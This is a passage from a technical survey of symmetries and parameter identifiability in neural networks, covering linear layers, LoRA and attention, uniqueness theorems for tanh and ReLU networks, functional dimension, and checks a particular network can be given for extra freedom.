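The fibre is then a copy of GL(n), with one point for each G. *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (2024) states the same result for the two matrices that produce attention scores. When the inner width a is smaller than the outer dimension, almost every fibre is a copy of GL(a) and has dimension a².

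This copy of GL(n) has two separate pieces, because the determinant of G can be positive or negative but not zero. The matrix that swaps two units has determinant −1, so no continuous path of equivalent weights connects a network to its copy with two units swapped. The matrix that cycles three units has determinant 1, so such a path exists. All n! orderings of the units lie in these two pieces, whereas in a ReLU layer, where the symmetries are reordering and rescaling, each ordering has its own piece.

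### Hidden layers wider than the rank of the product

The worked example does not meet the rank condition. Its W₂ has one row, so the product has rank 1, while the hidden layer has two units. Every G still preserves the function, but the fibre also contains networks that no G can produce from the example. One has incoming weights (3, 1) and (0, 0) and outgoing weights 1 and 5. It computes 3x₁ + x₂ because its second unit is always zero. No G can produce it because the example's W₁ is the identity, and no invertible matrix turns the identity into a matrix with a row of zeros.

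*Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (Tran, Guérand and colleagues, 2026) uses the smallest case, the function x → abx, to show that the rescaling group does not always connect all the parameters that give the same function. If ab is not zero, multiplying a by c and b by 1/c reaches every pair with the same product. If ab = 0, the pairs split into three orbits: a = 0 with b nonzero, b = 0 with a nonzero, and both zero.

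A wide layer generally leaves weights undetermined in two ways. If W₁ never produces activity along some hidden directions, the outgoing weights for those directions are free. If W₂ maps some hidden directions to zero, W₁ can send any combination of the inputs there. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derive a formula for every solution of a two-layer linear regression problem, with a separate term for each of these freedoms. A further term covers solutions where W₁ mixes irrelevant inputs into hidden directions that the output uses, so that W₂ has to cancel them using other hidden directions.

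This freedom can have many more dimensions than GL(n) when the product's rank is below the hidden width. For example, a layer with 4,096 inputs, 16 hidden units and 4,096 outputs has a fibre of 16² = 256 dimensions if the product has rank 16. If the product has rank 8 and W₁ still has full row rank, the row space of W₁ must contain the 8 input directions that the product depends on, but its other 8 dimensions are free. Each free dimension adds 4,096 − 16 = 4,080 degrees of freedom, for a total of 256 + 8 × 4,080 = 32,896.

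The extra networks also join the pieces of the fibre. Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019) prove in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* that with one hidden layer, the fibre has two connected pieces if the layer's width equals the rank of the product, and one if the layer is wider. With more hidden layers, the number of pieces doubles for each hidden layer whose width equals that rank.

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, classify the possible weight matrices when the bases of the inputs and outputs can change too. With these changes allowed, there are only finitely many types for any list of layer widths. For example, pairs of 2-by-2 matrices whose product is zero fall into six types, one for each pair of ranks that add up to at most 2.

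### What a change of basis preserves

*Symmetries of Neural Networks* raises the question of whether what the function determines can be described more directly than as a class of equivalent weights. For a linear join it can, because the function determines only the product W₂W₁. Anything computed from this product, including its rank and singular values, is therefore an invariant. The singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions.

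Every G also preserves two facts about the separate matrices: the row space of W₁ and the column space of W₂. The row space of W₁ contains the input directions that affect the hidden layer at all. It also determines which linear functions of the input someone could read off the hidden layer with a suitable set of weights. The column space of W₂ contains the output directions that the hidden layer can influence. Cesista, Simal and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Muon*, prove the invariance with projection matrices. The matrix that projects onto the column space of W₂ is

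P = W₂(W₂ᵀW₂)⁻¹W₂ᵀ,

and replacing W₂ with W₂G⁻¹ leaves P the same because the factors of G cancel.

When a layer is wider than the rank of the product, W₁ can have different row spaces in different factorizations of that product. In the example, the row space of W₁ = I is the whole plane, but with incoming weights of (3, 1) and (0, 0) it is only a line. The row space of W₁ always contains the row space of the product.

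The table compares the worked example before and after the change by G.

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Product | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Rank of the product | 1 | 1 |
| Singular value of the product | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Row space of W₁ | whole plane | whole plane |
| Column space of W₂ | whole output line | whole output line |
| Incoming weights of unit 1 | (1, 0) | (3, 1) |
| Angle between the units' incoming weights | 90° | 71.6° |
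| Zeros in W₁ | 2 | 1 |
| Zeros in W₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Singular values of W₁ | 1 and 1 | 3.18 and 0.94 |

The last five rows describe only the chosen basis. If W₁ has full row rank, some G makes its rows perpendicular and of length 1, and another G makes two of them almost parallel. The function of a linear layer therefore does not support statements such as "these two units detect similar things" or "this unit uses few inputs".

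### Same function, different representation, and the reverse

Comparisons of whole hidden layers can also depend on the choice of basis. Braun and colleagues record the similarities between inputs in the matrix HᵀH. Each column of H is the hidden vector for one input, so each entry of HᵀH is the dot product of two hidden vectors. Changing the basis by G turns HᵀH into HᵀGᵀGH, which equals HᵀH for every H only if G is a rotation or reflection.

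In the worked example, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) originally have perpendicular hidden vectors, so their cosine similarity is 0. After the change by G, their hidden vectors are (3, 0) and (1, 1), which have a dot product of 3 and a cosine similarity of 0.71. The layer now represents two unrelated inputs as similar, although the output for each input is unchanged.

As an extreme example, Braun and colleagues took a task in which a linear network learns where items belong in a hierarchy, and chose a perfect solution in which the items' hidden vectors, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant. The similarity matrix had plenty of structure, but it did not reflect the hierarchy. They also prove that the same variety of hidden activity is available among the least-squares solutions, which all have the same product W₂W₁. The result therefore does not depend on the fact that some perfect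 solutions agree only on the training inputs.

Matching representations do not imply matching functions either. If two networks both have W₁ = I, and one has outgoing weights (3, 1) and the other (1, −2), their hidden activity is identical but they compute different functions.

These results affect common ways of comparing networks. Braun and colleagues let weights wander at random among equivalent solutions and tried to predict one network's hidden activity from another's by linear regression. On average, predictions were only slightly better between networks with the same function than between networks with different ones. The cause was the extra freedom in the weights of wide layers, not an invertible G, which regression can undo. Some networks also carried inputs irrelevant to the task, and regression from networks without those inputs could not predict that part of the activity. In another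 simulation, a linear decoder trained on the initial hidden activity soon failed as the weights wandered, while the network's own output stayed the same.

Requiring robustness to noise in the weights narrows the choice of weight matrices, and choosing the smallest possible weights fixes the hidden activity on the training inputs up to rotation and reflection. Good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not narrow the choice, because both depend only on the product of the matrices.

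Braun and colleagues also took a ReLU network with 1,024 units, trained to classify handwritten digits, and reshaped its hidden activity into a picture of two elephants. This is weaker evidence about symmetries because they preserved only the network's predicted labels on the training set, not the function it computes.

### Recognizing linear joins in practice

One can find these joins by following a vector from the weight matrix that produces it to the next weight matrix applied to it. If every step in between treats the vector as a whole, the choice of axes is free. An operation that acts on each coordinate separately usually fixes the axes. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) attributes the rotation and scaling freedom of attention layers to the absence of element-wise nonlinearities between their projections.

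Deep linear networks, which theorists use as simplified models of learning, have no nonlinearity between any of their layers, so the basis of each hidden layer can be changed by its own invertible matrix without changing the network's function. The same freedom exists in a linear bottleneck, where a designer replaces a 512-by-512 matrix with a map from 512 dimensions down to 16 and another back up to 512, with no activation function between them. The 16 middle coordinates are arbitrary, but changing them doesn't affect the first map's row space, which is the 16-dimensional part of the input that passes through.

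Low-rank adapters have the same structure. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a large model by keeping a weight matrix W fixed and adding a product BA of two thin matrices with inner width r. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) tested how much this ambiguity matters when learning about an adapter from its weights. They took image-generator adapters, each trained on photographs of celebrities with particular facial features, and tried to identify those features from the weights alone. Guessing would score 50%. Three models that read the raw factors B and A scored between 49% and 61%, while two that accounted for the GL(r) freedom scored about 90%.

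The gain was not universal. On adapters that a language model had learned from text expressing different emotions, one of the two symmetry-aware models scored 61%, but the other scored 48%, no better than the models that read the raw factors. Even when a model handles the symmetry, the weights may be hard to read for other reasons. *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) states that a prediction is independent of the choice of factors exactly when it stays the same as each adapted layer's factors are transformed by their own invertible matrix.

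The choice of factors also affects training. *LoRA Done RITE* (2024) shows that most common optimizers can change the product BA differently depending on which factors they start from, even if the factors differ only by a single scale. Cesista and colleagues derive an update to the product that is the same for every choice of factors. Gradient-based scores have a similar weakness, since *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that rescaling paired projections can change the size and ranking of their gradients.

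Attention layers contain two linear joins in each head, although attention as a whole is nonlinear. A head multiplies each token's vector by a matrix Q to get a query and by a matrix K to get a key. The score for tokens x and y is

(Qx)ᵀ(Ky) = xᵀQᵀKy,

so only the product QᵀK matters. Replacing Q with GQ and K with (G⁻¹)ᵀK preserves it for any invertible G. François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, allow only rotations and reflections here, because they multiply queries and keys by the same matrix. Using different matrices for the two gives the full GL freedom.

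The other join is between the value matrix V and the output matrix O. The head averages the vectors Vx over the tokens, using weights computed from the scores, and multiplies the result by O. Each averaging weight is a single number that multiplies a whole vector, so G can be factored out of the average, and the head's output depends on V and O only through the product OV.

Position encodings can reduce this freedom. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) analyses rotary encoding, which many current language models use. It inserts a rotation between Q and K that depends on the distance between the tokens and turns the coordinates in pairs. G must commute with all these rotations, so it can only rotate and rescale each pair of coordinates separately. For a head with 128 dimensions, the query-key freedom falls from 16,384 dimensions to 128, while the value-output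 freedom stays at 16,384. The paper proves that these changes and reordering the heads are the only symmetries if all four matrices of every head have full rank and the heads' score functions are nonzero and distinct. *GaugeQuant* (2026) points out that query heads that share one set of keys and values must also share one change of basis.

Two arrangements are not linear joins, though they resemble them. In an MLP layer, the matrix after the activation function acts linearly on the hidden activity H, so HW = (HR)(RᵀW) for any rotation R. But as *GaugeQuant* notes, the weights cannot fully absorb R, because an activation function sits between H and the preceding weight matrix. Gated MLP layers compute one vector without an activation function, then multiply it coordinate by coordinate by a second vector, the gate. With the gate fixed, *Same Function, Different Gradients* lists only a separate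 rescaling of each coordinate as a symmetry, because mixing coordinates would pair them with the wrong entries of the gate.

### Between GL(n) and a fixed set of axes

Dividing the hidden vector by its length is a radial activation function, so it allows any change of basis in O(n). The only other change it allows is an overall scale, which the division cancels. RMSNorm, a normalization step in many transformers, works this way once its learned scale for each coordinate is folded into the next matrix. The freedom to rotate the residual stream therefore holds strictly for networks with RMSNorm, as Tran and colleagues note in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out one direction, so networks with LayerNorm need to be reparameterized before they have this freedom.

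## When the function fixes the units up to order and scale

Showing that a layer's units are identifiable requires both listing its symmetries and proving that any two weight settings with the same function differ only by those symmetries.

Such proofs exist for both tanh and ReLU networks, and they rely on marks that each unit leaves on the function. A ReLU unit leaves a fold, while a tanh unit leaves a mark that appears only when the input is a complex number.

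### One hidden layer of tanh units

Take a network with n tanh units and the output

v₁·tanh(w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₙ·tanh(wₙ·x + bₙ) + c,

where wᵢ, bᵢ and vᵢ are unit i's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, and c is the output bias. Sussmann's 1992 theorem applies to irreducible networks. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026), in *Irreducible Shallow Tanh Neural Networks Are a Manifold*, define these by three conditions:

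- No unit has incoming weights that are all zero. Such a unit would be constant.
- No unit has outgoing weights that are all zero. Such a unit would not affect the output.
- No two units have the same incoming weights and bias, or exactly opposite ones. One unit could do the work of both.

If two irreducible networks compute the same function, they have the same number of units and differ only by reordering and sign flips. In an irreducible network with n units, different combinations of these changes always give different weights, so exactly 2ⁿ·n! irreducible weight settings compute the function. For three units, that is 48. A reducible network with n units cannot compute it, because removing or merging its spare units would leave an irreducible network with the same function but fewer than n units, which the theorem rules out.

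The proof uses the fact that if no two units are equal up to sign, the functions tanh(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) and the constant 1 are linearly independent, meaning that a weighted sum of them is zero everywhere only if every coefficient is zero. Subtracting one network from another with the same function gives such a sum, equal to zero everywhere. If a unit in one network had no counterpart in the other, its coefficient in this sum would be its outgoing weight, which would have to be zero, contradicting irreducibility. So every unit has a counterpart with the same or opposite incoming weights and bias, and for the two terms to cancel, their outgoing weights must match up to the same sign.

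For a single input t, a short argument with complex numbers shows the independence. Tanh has poles, where it becomes infinite, at odd multiples of iπ/2. The poles of tanh(wt + b) closest to the real line therefore lie directly above and below −b/w, at a distance of π/(2|w|). The units with the largest |w| have the closest poles. Two of them can share one of these poles only if they also have the same −b/w, which would make them equal up to sign. So only one term of the sum becomes infinite at each of these poles, and the sum can be zero only if that term's coefficient is zero. Removing these units and repeating the argument deals with the rest. With several inputs, the same argument works along a line through the input space, chosen so that no two units coincide on it.

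### Deep tanh networks

In *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, Fefferman (1994) proved a similar theorem for any number of layers. Fefferman and Markel give its conditions in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*. All weights and biases must be nonzero, and the biases within a layer must have different absolute values. When one unit feeds two units in the next layer, the ratio of the two weights must not be a fraction whose denominator is below a bound that depends on the layer's width. Almost all weight settings meet these conditions. Two networks that meet them and have the same output must have the same number of layers, the same widths and the same weights, up to reordering and sign flips.

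Fefferman and Markel's proof sketch also uses poles. They vary one input as a complex number and use the activation tanh(x/2), which has poles at odd multiples of iπ. The poles of a first-layer unit are evenly spaced along a vertical line. For example, a unit with weight 2 and bias 3 has poles at real part −1.5, spaced π apart. The spacing gives the size of the weight, and the position of the line then gives the bias, up to a sign that the two share.

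A second-layer unit applies tanh to a sum that includes the first-layer units. Near a first-layer pole, this sum grows without limit and passes through infinitely many odd multiples of iπ, each of which gives the second-layer unit a pole. Second-layer poles therefore accumulate at every first-layer pole, and third-layer poles accumulate at every second-layer pole. Working backwards from the output, one finds each earlier layer's poles at the points where the next layer's poles accumulate, and the number of levels is the number of layers. Near each of these points, the poles form spiral arms, one for each unit of the next layer, and the positions of the poles along an arm give the size of a weight.

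The condition on ratios lets the proof sort a set of poles into evenly spaced sequences. The odd and even integers together make up all the integers, so two units with such poles could look like one. Fefferman and Markel did not think their conditions were the weakest possible, and they left open what the weakest would be.

### How a ReLU network's function shows its units

A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units computes a function made of linear pieces that meet along folds. Each unit switches on or off where w·x + b = 0, which is a point for one input, a line for two, and a hyperplane for more.

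The location of the fold determines (w, b) up to a nonzero factor, because multiplying both by the same nonzero number does not change where w·x + b is zero. Perpendicular to the fold, toward the active side, the unit's input rises at the rate |w|, the length of w, so the slope of the output changes by v|w|, where v is the outgoing weight. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove this for any number of inputs and outputs in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, and show that the changes add up if several units fold along the same hyperplane. The function can determine the product v|w| but not v and |w| separately.

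Suppose a network with one input and two hidden units computes this function:

| Input | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| x below 1 | 13 − 4x | −4 |
| x from 1 to 3 | 2x + 7 | 2 |
| x above 3 | 6x − 5 | 6 |

The function folds at x = 1, where its slope rises by 6, and at x = 3, where its slope rises by 4. If we fix the scale by setting |w| = 1, the unit that folds at 1 contributes either 6·ReLU(x − 1) or 6·ReLU(1 − x), and the unit that folds at 3 contributes either 4·ReLU(x − 3) or 4·ReLU(3 − x).

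A fold alone does not show which side is active. The slope changes by the same amount in both cases, and 4·ReLU(x − 3) differs from 4·ReLU(3 − x) only by 4x − 12, a straight line with no fold. The rest of the function settles the question here. Far to the left, only units with negative w are active, so the slope there is minus the sum of their slope changes. The four combinations of sides would give slopes of 0, −6, −4 and −10. The actual slope is −4, so only the unit that folds at 3 is active on its left. The value at x = 1 then gives an output bias of 1, and the network is

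6·ReLU(x − 1) + 4·ReLU(3 − x) + 1.

The network that produced the table was 3·ReLU(2x − 2) + 4·ReLU(3 − x) + 1, which is the same up to positive rescaling.

As in the earlier tent example, reversing the active sides of some units can leave the function unchanged only if their products of v and w add up to zero, which requires an exact coincidence among the weights. If there is no such coincidence and each unit has its own visible fold, any other network of the same width that computes the same function must have exactly one unit for each fold, active on the same side. So for almost all weights, the function of a ReLU network with one hidden layer determines its units up to order and positive scale.

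### Bent folds in deeper networks

The folds of a second-layer unit are not straight, because its input is itself a function with folds. Suppose the first layer computes ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and one of the second-layer units receives

z = ReLU(x₁) + 2·ReLU(x₂) − 2.

This unit folds where z = 0. Where x₁ < 0, the fold is the horizontal line x₂ = 1. Where both inputs are positive, it slopes down along x₁ + 2x₂ = 2. Where x₂ < 0, it is the vertical line x₁ = 2. The fold bends exactly where it crosses the folds of the first-layer units.

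The bends in the fold determine the weights. Where both inputs are positive, the fold is perpendicular to (1, 2), so the gradient of z (its rates of change in the two input directions) is (1, 2) up to scale. Crossing below the line x₂ = 0 switches off only the unit ReLU(x₂), so the gradient can change only by a multiple of (0, 1). Below that line the fold is vertical, so the gradient must be a multiple of (1, 0). The change must therefore be −2·(0, 1), so the weight from ReLU(x₂) is 2. The bend at x₁ = 0 gives a weight of 1 in the same way, and the position of the fold gives the bias of −2.

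The bends also show which side of a first-layer fold is active. If the unit that folds at x₂ = 0 were active below the line instead of above it, only the other unit could contribute to the gradient above the line. That unit depends only on x₁, so it could not produce the 2 in the gradient (1, 2).

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, turned this into a method for recovering whole networks. They prove that, for almost all networks whose function changes at every fold, a unit's fold bends exactly where it crosses the folds of units in earlier layers. If neither fold bends at a crossing, the two units are in the same layer. The assumption that the function changes at every fold can fail if a later layer is entirely switched off for some inputs, because the output is then constant and hides the earlier folds. To recover the weights, they also require the folds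 of any two connected units to cross.

Their algorithm only needs to query the network, that is, to choose inputs and observe the outputs:

1. It queries the network along random lines and finds the points where the slope changes, by a method like binary search.
2. It tests many short lines around each point to find the direction of the fold there.
3. It checks whether the fold continues straight far from the point. If so, the fold belongs to a first-layer unit.
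4. It follows the other folds to where they cross the known ones and measures the bends. These give the next layer's weights and the active sides of the layer before.

Rolnick and Körding tried this method on small networks, some untrained and some trained to classify handwritten digits or to memorize 1,000 random points. It recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and most of the second layer of two-layer networks, with very small errors. The number of queries grew in proportion to the width of the first layer. The method missed a small fraction of the second-layer weights, some of which the function may not determine. For example, if a first-layer unit is off whenever a second-layer unit is on, a small change to the weight between them has no effect on the output. Rolnick and Körding note that adding noise to the outputs would defeat the method.

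### Which other networks a theorem rules out

If a network meets Rolnick and Körding's conditions, their method recovers its weights, but it does not rule out another network that has the same function and fails the conditions. Grillo and Montúfar therefore distinguish whether a weight setting is unique among all settings of the architecture, among all generic settings, or only among settings that meet the same special conditions.

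A setting is generic here if it meets two conditions. First, within each region of input space defined by the earlier layers, the folds of the next layer must be in general position (for example, no three lines in a plane meet at one point) and must avoid the region's corners. Second, if any set of units is deleted, the product of the weight matrices of consecutive layers must have the highest rank that the remaining widths allow. Almost all settings meet both conditions. The rank condition is also needed to determine which sides are active in the last hidden layer, because there are no later folds to use for this. Reversing some of these units could leave the function unchanged only if certain products of weight matrices were zero, which the rank condition rules out.

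Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, studied architectures whose layers never get wider from input to output. For each such architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in every hidden layer, they construct a network whose function no other generic network computes, apart from reordered and rescaled copies. This shows that reordering and positive rescaling are the only changes that preserve the function for every setting of the architecture's parameters, though a particular trained network may have others.

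Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, give conditions that apply to particular networks. They suppose that two networks agree on some set of inputs Ω, which need not be the whole input space. For every hidden layer, they require that:

- the rows of its weight matrix are linearly independent, so the layer is no wider than the one before;
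- every unit's fold passes through the interior of the set of values that reach the layer from Ω;
- the later layers do not hide any of these folds from the output;
- the folds of later layers never combine into a complete hyperplane, which one could mistake for a fold of this layer.

If both networks meet these conditions and compute the same function on Ω, they differ only by reordering and positive rescaling of their units. The proof recovers the first layer from complete hyperplanes in the input space. Once that layer's weights are known, the proof treats the second layer as the first layer of a smaller network, and continues through the layers in order.

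The condition on Ω is necessary because a fold outside Ω cannot be located from the function's values inside it. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give the example ReLU(x + a) − a. For every positive a, this equals x on all inputs above 1, so those inputs cannot determine a. Tanh networks do not have this problem because, as Bioli and colleagues point out, two that agree on any open region agree everywhere. Neither theorem covers agreement on a finite dataset.

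The theorems for deep networks compare as follows. "Equivalent" means equal up to reordering and sign flips for tanh, and up to reordering and positive rescaling for ReLU.

| Theorem | Settings it covers | Other settings it proves equivalent if they have the same function |
|---|---|---|
| Fefferman, tanh | All that meet the conditions | Those that meet the conditions, at any depth and width |
| Rolnick and Körding, ReLU | Almost all that meet the conditions | Those that meet the conditions |
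| Phuong and Lampert, ReLU | At least one for each non-widening architecture | Generic settings |
| Bona-Pellissier and colleagues, ReLU | All that meet the conditions | Those that meet the conditions, even if they agree only on Ω |
| Grillo and Montúfar, ReLU | An open set for each architecture with at least two inputs and two units per hidden layer | All settings of the architecture |

Grillo and Montúfar's theorem, from May 2026, is the only one of the ReLU results in the table that rules out every other setting of the same architecture. It also allows layers to widen and narrow in any order. The proof has three steps:

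1. They construct networks in which every unit's fold crosses the folds of all units in the adjacent layers, and in which all these crossings are visible in the output. To do this, they make the folds of each layer nearly parallel within a small region and place the next layer's folds across them.
2. They show that for generic settings, the function itself determines where the folds are, how they bend and which ones cross. Any other generic setting with the same function therefore meets Rolnick and Körding's conditions too, so it is equivalent.
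3. They show that non-generic settings produce a set of functions with fewer dimensions. Most of the constructed functions lie outside this set, so no non-generic setting can compute them.

Grigsby and colleagues had earlier treated architectures with no layer narrower than the input. Grillo and Montúfar argue that this proof directly gives uniqueness only among networks that meet Rolnick and Körding's conditions. They add that its construction does not seem to guarantee that all the crossings are visible, because a later layer can be switched off around one of them. Their own theorem closes this gap for networks with at least two inputs.

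### Functional dimension

The theorem also determines how many independent numbers are needed to describe the functions an architecture can compute. For any finite list of inputs, the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights and biases form a matrix. Its rank is the number of independent ways that small changes to the weights and biases can change those outputs. The functional dimension of the architecture is the largest rank that any choice of weights, biases and inputs can give.

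For ReLU networks with at least two inputs and at least two units in every hidden layer, Grillo and Montúfar prove that this is the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units. Each hidden unit removes one dimension because its scale is arbitrary.

A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 13 parameters (6 incoming weights, 3 hidden biases, 3 outgoing weights and 1 output bias). Its functional dimension is 13 − 3 = 10. Counting the folds gives the same result. Each fold is a line in the plane, which takes two numbers to describe, and its change of slope takes one more. Three folds therefore take nine numbers, and the output bias is the tenth. The choice of active side for each fold adds nothing to the count because it is discrete.

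Other activation functions give different totals for the same widths:

| Hidden layer | Weights and biases | Functional dimension |
|---|---|---|
| No activation function | 13 | 3 |
| ReLU | 13 | 10 |
| Tanh | 13 | 13 |

Without an activation function, the network can compute only a linear function of its two inputs plus a constant, which three numbers specify. A tanh network has no continuous symmetries to subtract from the parameter count, and Bioli and colleagues prove that the functions computed by irreducible tanh networks form a smooth surface with one dimension for each weight and bias.

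*Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) shows that the rank varies across the weight space of a ReLU network. In the example, the rank falls from 10 to 8 if one unit has an outgoing weight of zero, because small changes to that unit's incoming weights and bias then leave the function the same.

A rank of 10 rules out other nearby weights with the same function, except rescaled ones. It does not prove that the weights are identifiable, because distant weights, such as those of a network with some active sides reversed, could still give the same function.

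### An open set is not almost all

The word "most" in Grillo and Montúfar's title refers to architectures, not to weights. Every setting in an open set of weights can change slightly in any direction and stay in the set. Such a set has positive volume, so the identifiable settings are not isolated cases, but the set might still be a tiny part of the whole space.

For networks with one hidden layer, almost all weights are identifiable, with either tanh or ReLU. This is false in general for deeper ReLU networks. Grillo and Montúfar prove that many of the same architectures also have an open set of settings with extra continuous freedom, even though no unit is removable. Weights drawn at random from a normal distribution can therefore be identifiable or not, each with positive probability. The size of these probabilities is an open question. For networks with polynomial activation functions,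 by contrast, if one generic setting is identifiable, all generic settings are.

It is also unknown whether every ReLU architecture with a one-unit hidden layer has identifiable settings. Everything after such a layer depends on a single number, so the later folds cannot cross one another. Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some of these architectures have no identifiable settings.

### Do nearly equal functions have nearly equal units?

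All these theorems assume that two networks compute exactly the same function, but separately trained networks agree only approximately. Any conclusion about their units therefore requires a stability result, a proof that two networks with similar functions must have similar weights, up to the known symmetries.

Bioli and colleagues consider an irreducible tanh network with one hidden layer of n units, and a sequence of other networks of the same size whose functions approach its function on a bounded region, meaning that the average difference goes to zero. They prove that the weights in the sequence stay bounded. Together with uniqueness, this implies that the distance from the weights to the nearest of the original network's 2ⁿ·n! equivalent settings goes to zero. Otherwise, some of the networks would approach a different setting with the same function, which uniqueness rules out.

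Irreducibility matters here too. The network

100·tanh(x + 0.0001) − 100·tanh(x)

has outgoing weights of 100 and −100, but its output is never more than 0.01, because the slope of tanh is at most 1. It is therefore very close to a network that always outputs zero, whose weights can all be zero. The theorem does not forbid this because the zero network is reducible. It does apply to the network with the large weights, since that one is irreducible, but only to functions that are much closer to it than 0.01. The theorem does not give a figure for how close two functions must be, so it offers little practical assurance about networks with nearly duplicate units.

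ReLU networks can have the same problem. With three units, one can build a narrow tent:

100·ReLU(x + 0.0001) − 200·ReLU(x) + 100·ReLU(x − 0.0001).

The output is 0.01 at x = 0 and falls to zero within 0.0001 on either side. Any three-unit network with this function must produce slope changes of 100, −200 and 100, so every unit must have an incoming or outgoing weight of at least 10 in size. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a general result of this kind. For any depth, any activation function in practical use and at least three units in the first hidden layer, there are networks whose outputs shrink to zero everywhere while every set of weights that computes them grows without limit.

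The tent's height is close to zero, but its slope reaches 100. This suggests comparing the slopes of two functions as well as their values, as a Sobolev norm does. With such a norm, stability holds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases, under some further conditions on the weights. Comparing values alone is not enough, because two ReLU networks can give almost the same outputs on every input and still have very different units. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues wrote in 2023 that stability results for deep ReLU networks had yet to be established.

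## Checking a particular network for extra freedom

Reordering and positive rescaling preserve the function of every ReLU network. A particular network may have further symmetries because of its specific weight values. The uniqueness theorems of the previous section assume there are none, so anyone applying them to a trained network first has to check for these symmetries.

The table lists six cases. In its examples, x₁ and x₂ are inputs to the network and can be any numbers, while h₁ and h₂ come from an earlier ReLU layer and are never negative.

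| Case | Example | What is free | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead unit | ReLU(−h₁ − 2h₂ − 1) is always 0 | Its outgoing weights, and its incoming weights and bias while it stays off | All incoming weights and the bias are negative |
| Duplicate units | ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(2x₁) | How the two share their outgoing weight | One unit's incoming weights and bias are a positive multiple of the other's |
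| Group that cancels | ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁) | The incoming weights that the group shares | Units with equal incoming weights and biases have outgoing weights that add up to 0 |
| Always-active units | 2h₁ + h₂ + 1 and h₁ + 2h₂ + 1 | The basis, within limits | No incoming weight or bias is negative |
| Opposite orientations | ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) | The side of its fold on which each unit is active | The units' inputs, times their outgoing weights, add up to a constant |
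| Fold hidden by a later layer | ReLU(h₁ − h₂ − 1), where h₁ = ReLU(x₁) | The point where h₁ switches on | No unit in the next layer is on anywhere along the fold |

### Dead and duplicate units

If the input can be any vector, a first-layer unit with nonzero incoming weights is never dead, because it is active on one side of its fold. Later layers receive only nonnegative numbers, so a unit there can be off for every input. The sign test in the table is sufficient to show that a unit is dead, but a dead unit can fail the test because the earlier layers may produce only some of the nonnegative vectors. Running data through the network can prove that a unit is alive, but a unit that is off for a whole dataset may switch on for another input.

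Single weights can be free for a similar reason, such as the weight between two units that are never on together.

Outgoing weight can shift between duplicate units without changing their combined contribution. If ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(2x₁) have outgoing weights 3 and 1, they contribute 5·ReLU(x₁) in total, and so do the pairs 5 and 0, or −1 and 3. In *Notes on the Symmetries of 2-Layer ReLU-Networks*, Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu (2020) remove dead units and merge duplicates before looking for other sources of freedom. In a deeper layer, units with different weights can also be duplicates if the activity that reaches them lies in a plane on which their weighted sums are equal.

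### Units that switch sides

The identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z made it possible to reverse all three units of the tent function. The same thing can happen with several inputs. Take two networks, each with three hidden units and outgoing weights of 1:

A(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

B(x) = ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(−x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

Subtracting B from A and applying the identity to each pair of units gives x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ + x₂) = 0, so the networks compute the same function. Their units behave differently, as a few inputs show:

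| Input | Units of A | Units of B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 3 | 3 |
| (3, −1) | 3, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 3 |
| (−1, 0) | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

No reordering or positive rescaling of the units turns A into B. Positive rescaling keeps the direction of a unit's incoming weights, and none of A's directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), is a positive multiple of any in B. No unit can be removed either, because the function folds along three lines and each unit can make only one fold.

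Reordering or rescaling the units never changes whether some unit is active exactly when x₁ is positive. A has such a unit and B does not, although both have a unit that switches at x₁ = 0.

Reversing only some of A's units changes the function it computes. If only the first unit changes sides, for example, the output changes by x₁, which no bias can cancel. In general, a set of units can change sides together if their inputs, each multiplied by the unit's outgoing weight, add up to a constant, because the output bias can cancel a constant. Petzka and colleagues prove that, in a network with one hidden layer, one output and no dead or duplicate units, units that share a fold are the only source of freedom beyond order and scale.

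A sum comes out constant only by exact coincidence, and a small change to one weight makes it vary. If A's first outgoing weight were 1.1, reversing all three units would leave a remainder of 0.1x₁. Petzka and colleagues add that such coincidences may still matter in practice when they hold approximately. In this example, a network close to A computes nearly the same function as one close to B.

Their paper gives an example of a group that cancels, a network of six units with inputs x, −x, y, −y, x + y and −x − y and outgoing weights 1, −1, 1, −1, −1 and 1. Each unit is active on a different half of the plane, but the network's output is always zero. Apart from the names of the inputs, this network is the same as A minus B.

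Two units can also share a fold and be active on opposite sides of it. Since

v₁·ReLU(z) + v₂·ReLU(−z) = v₁z + (v₁ + v₂)·ReLU(−z),

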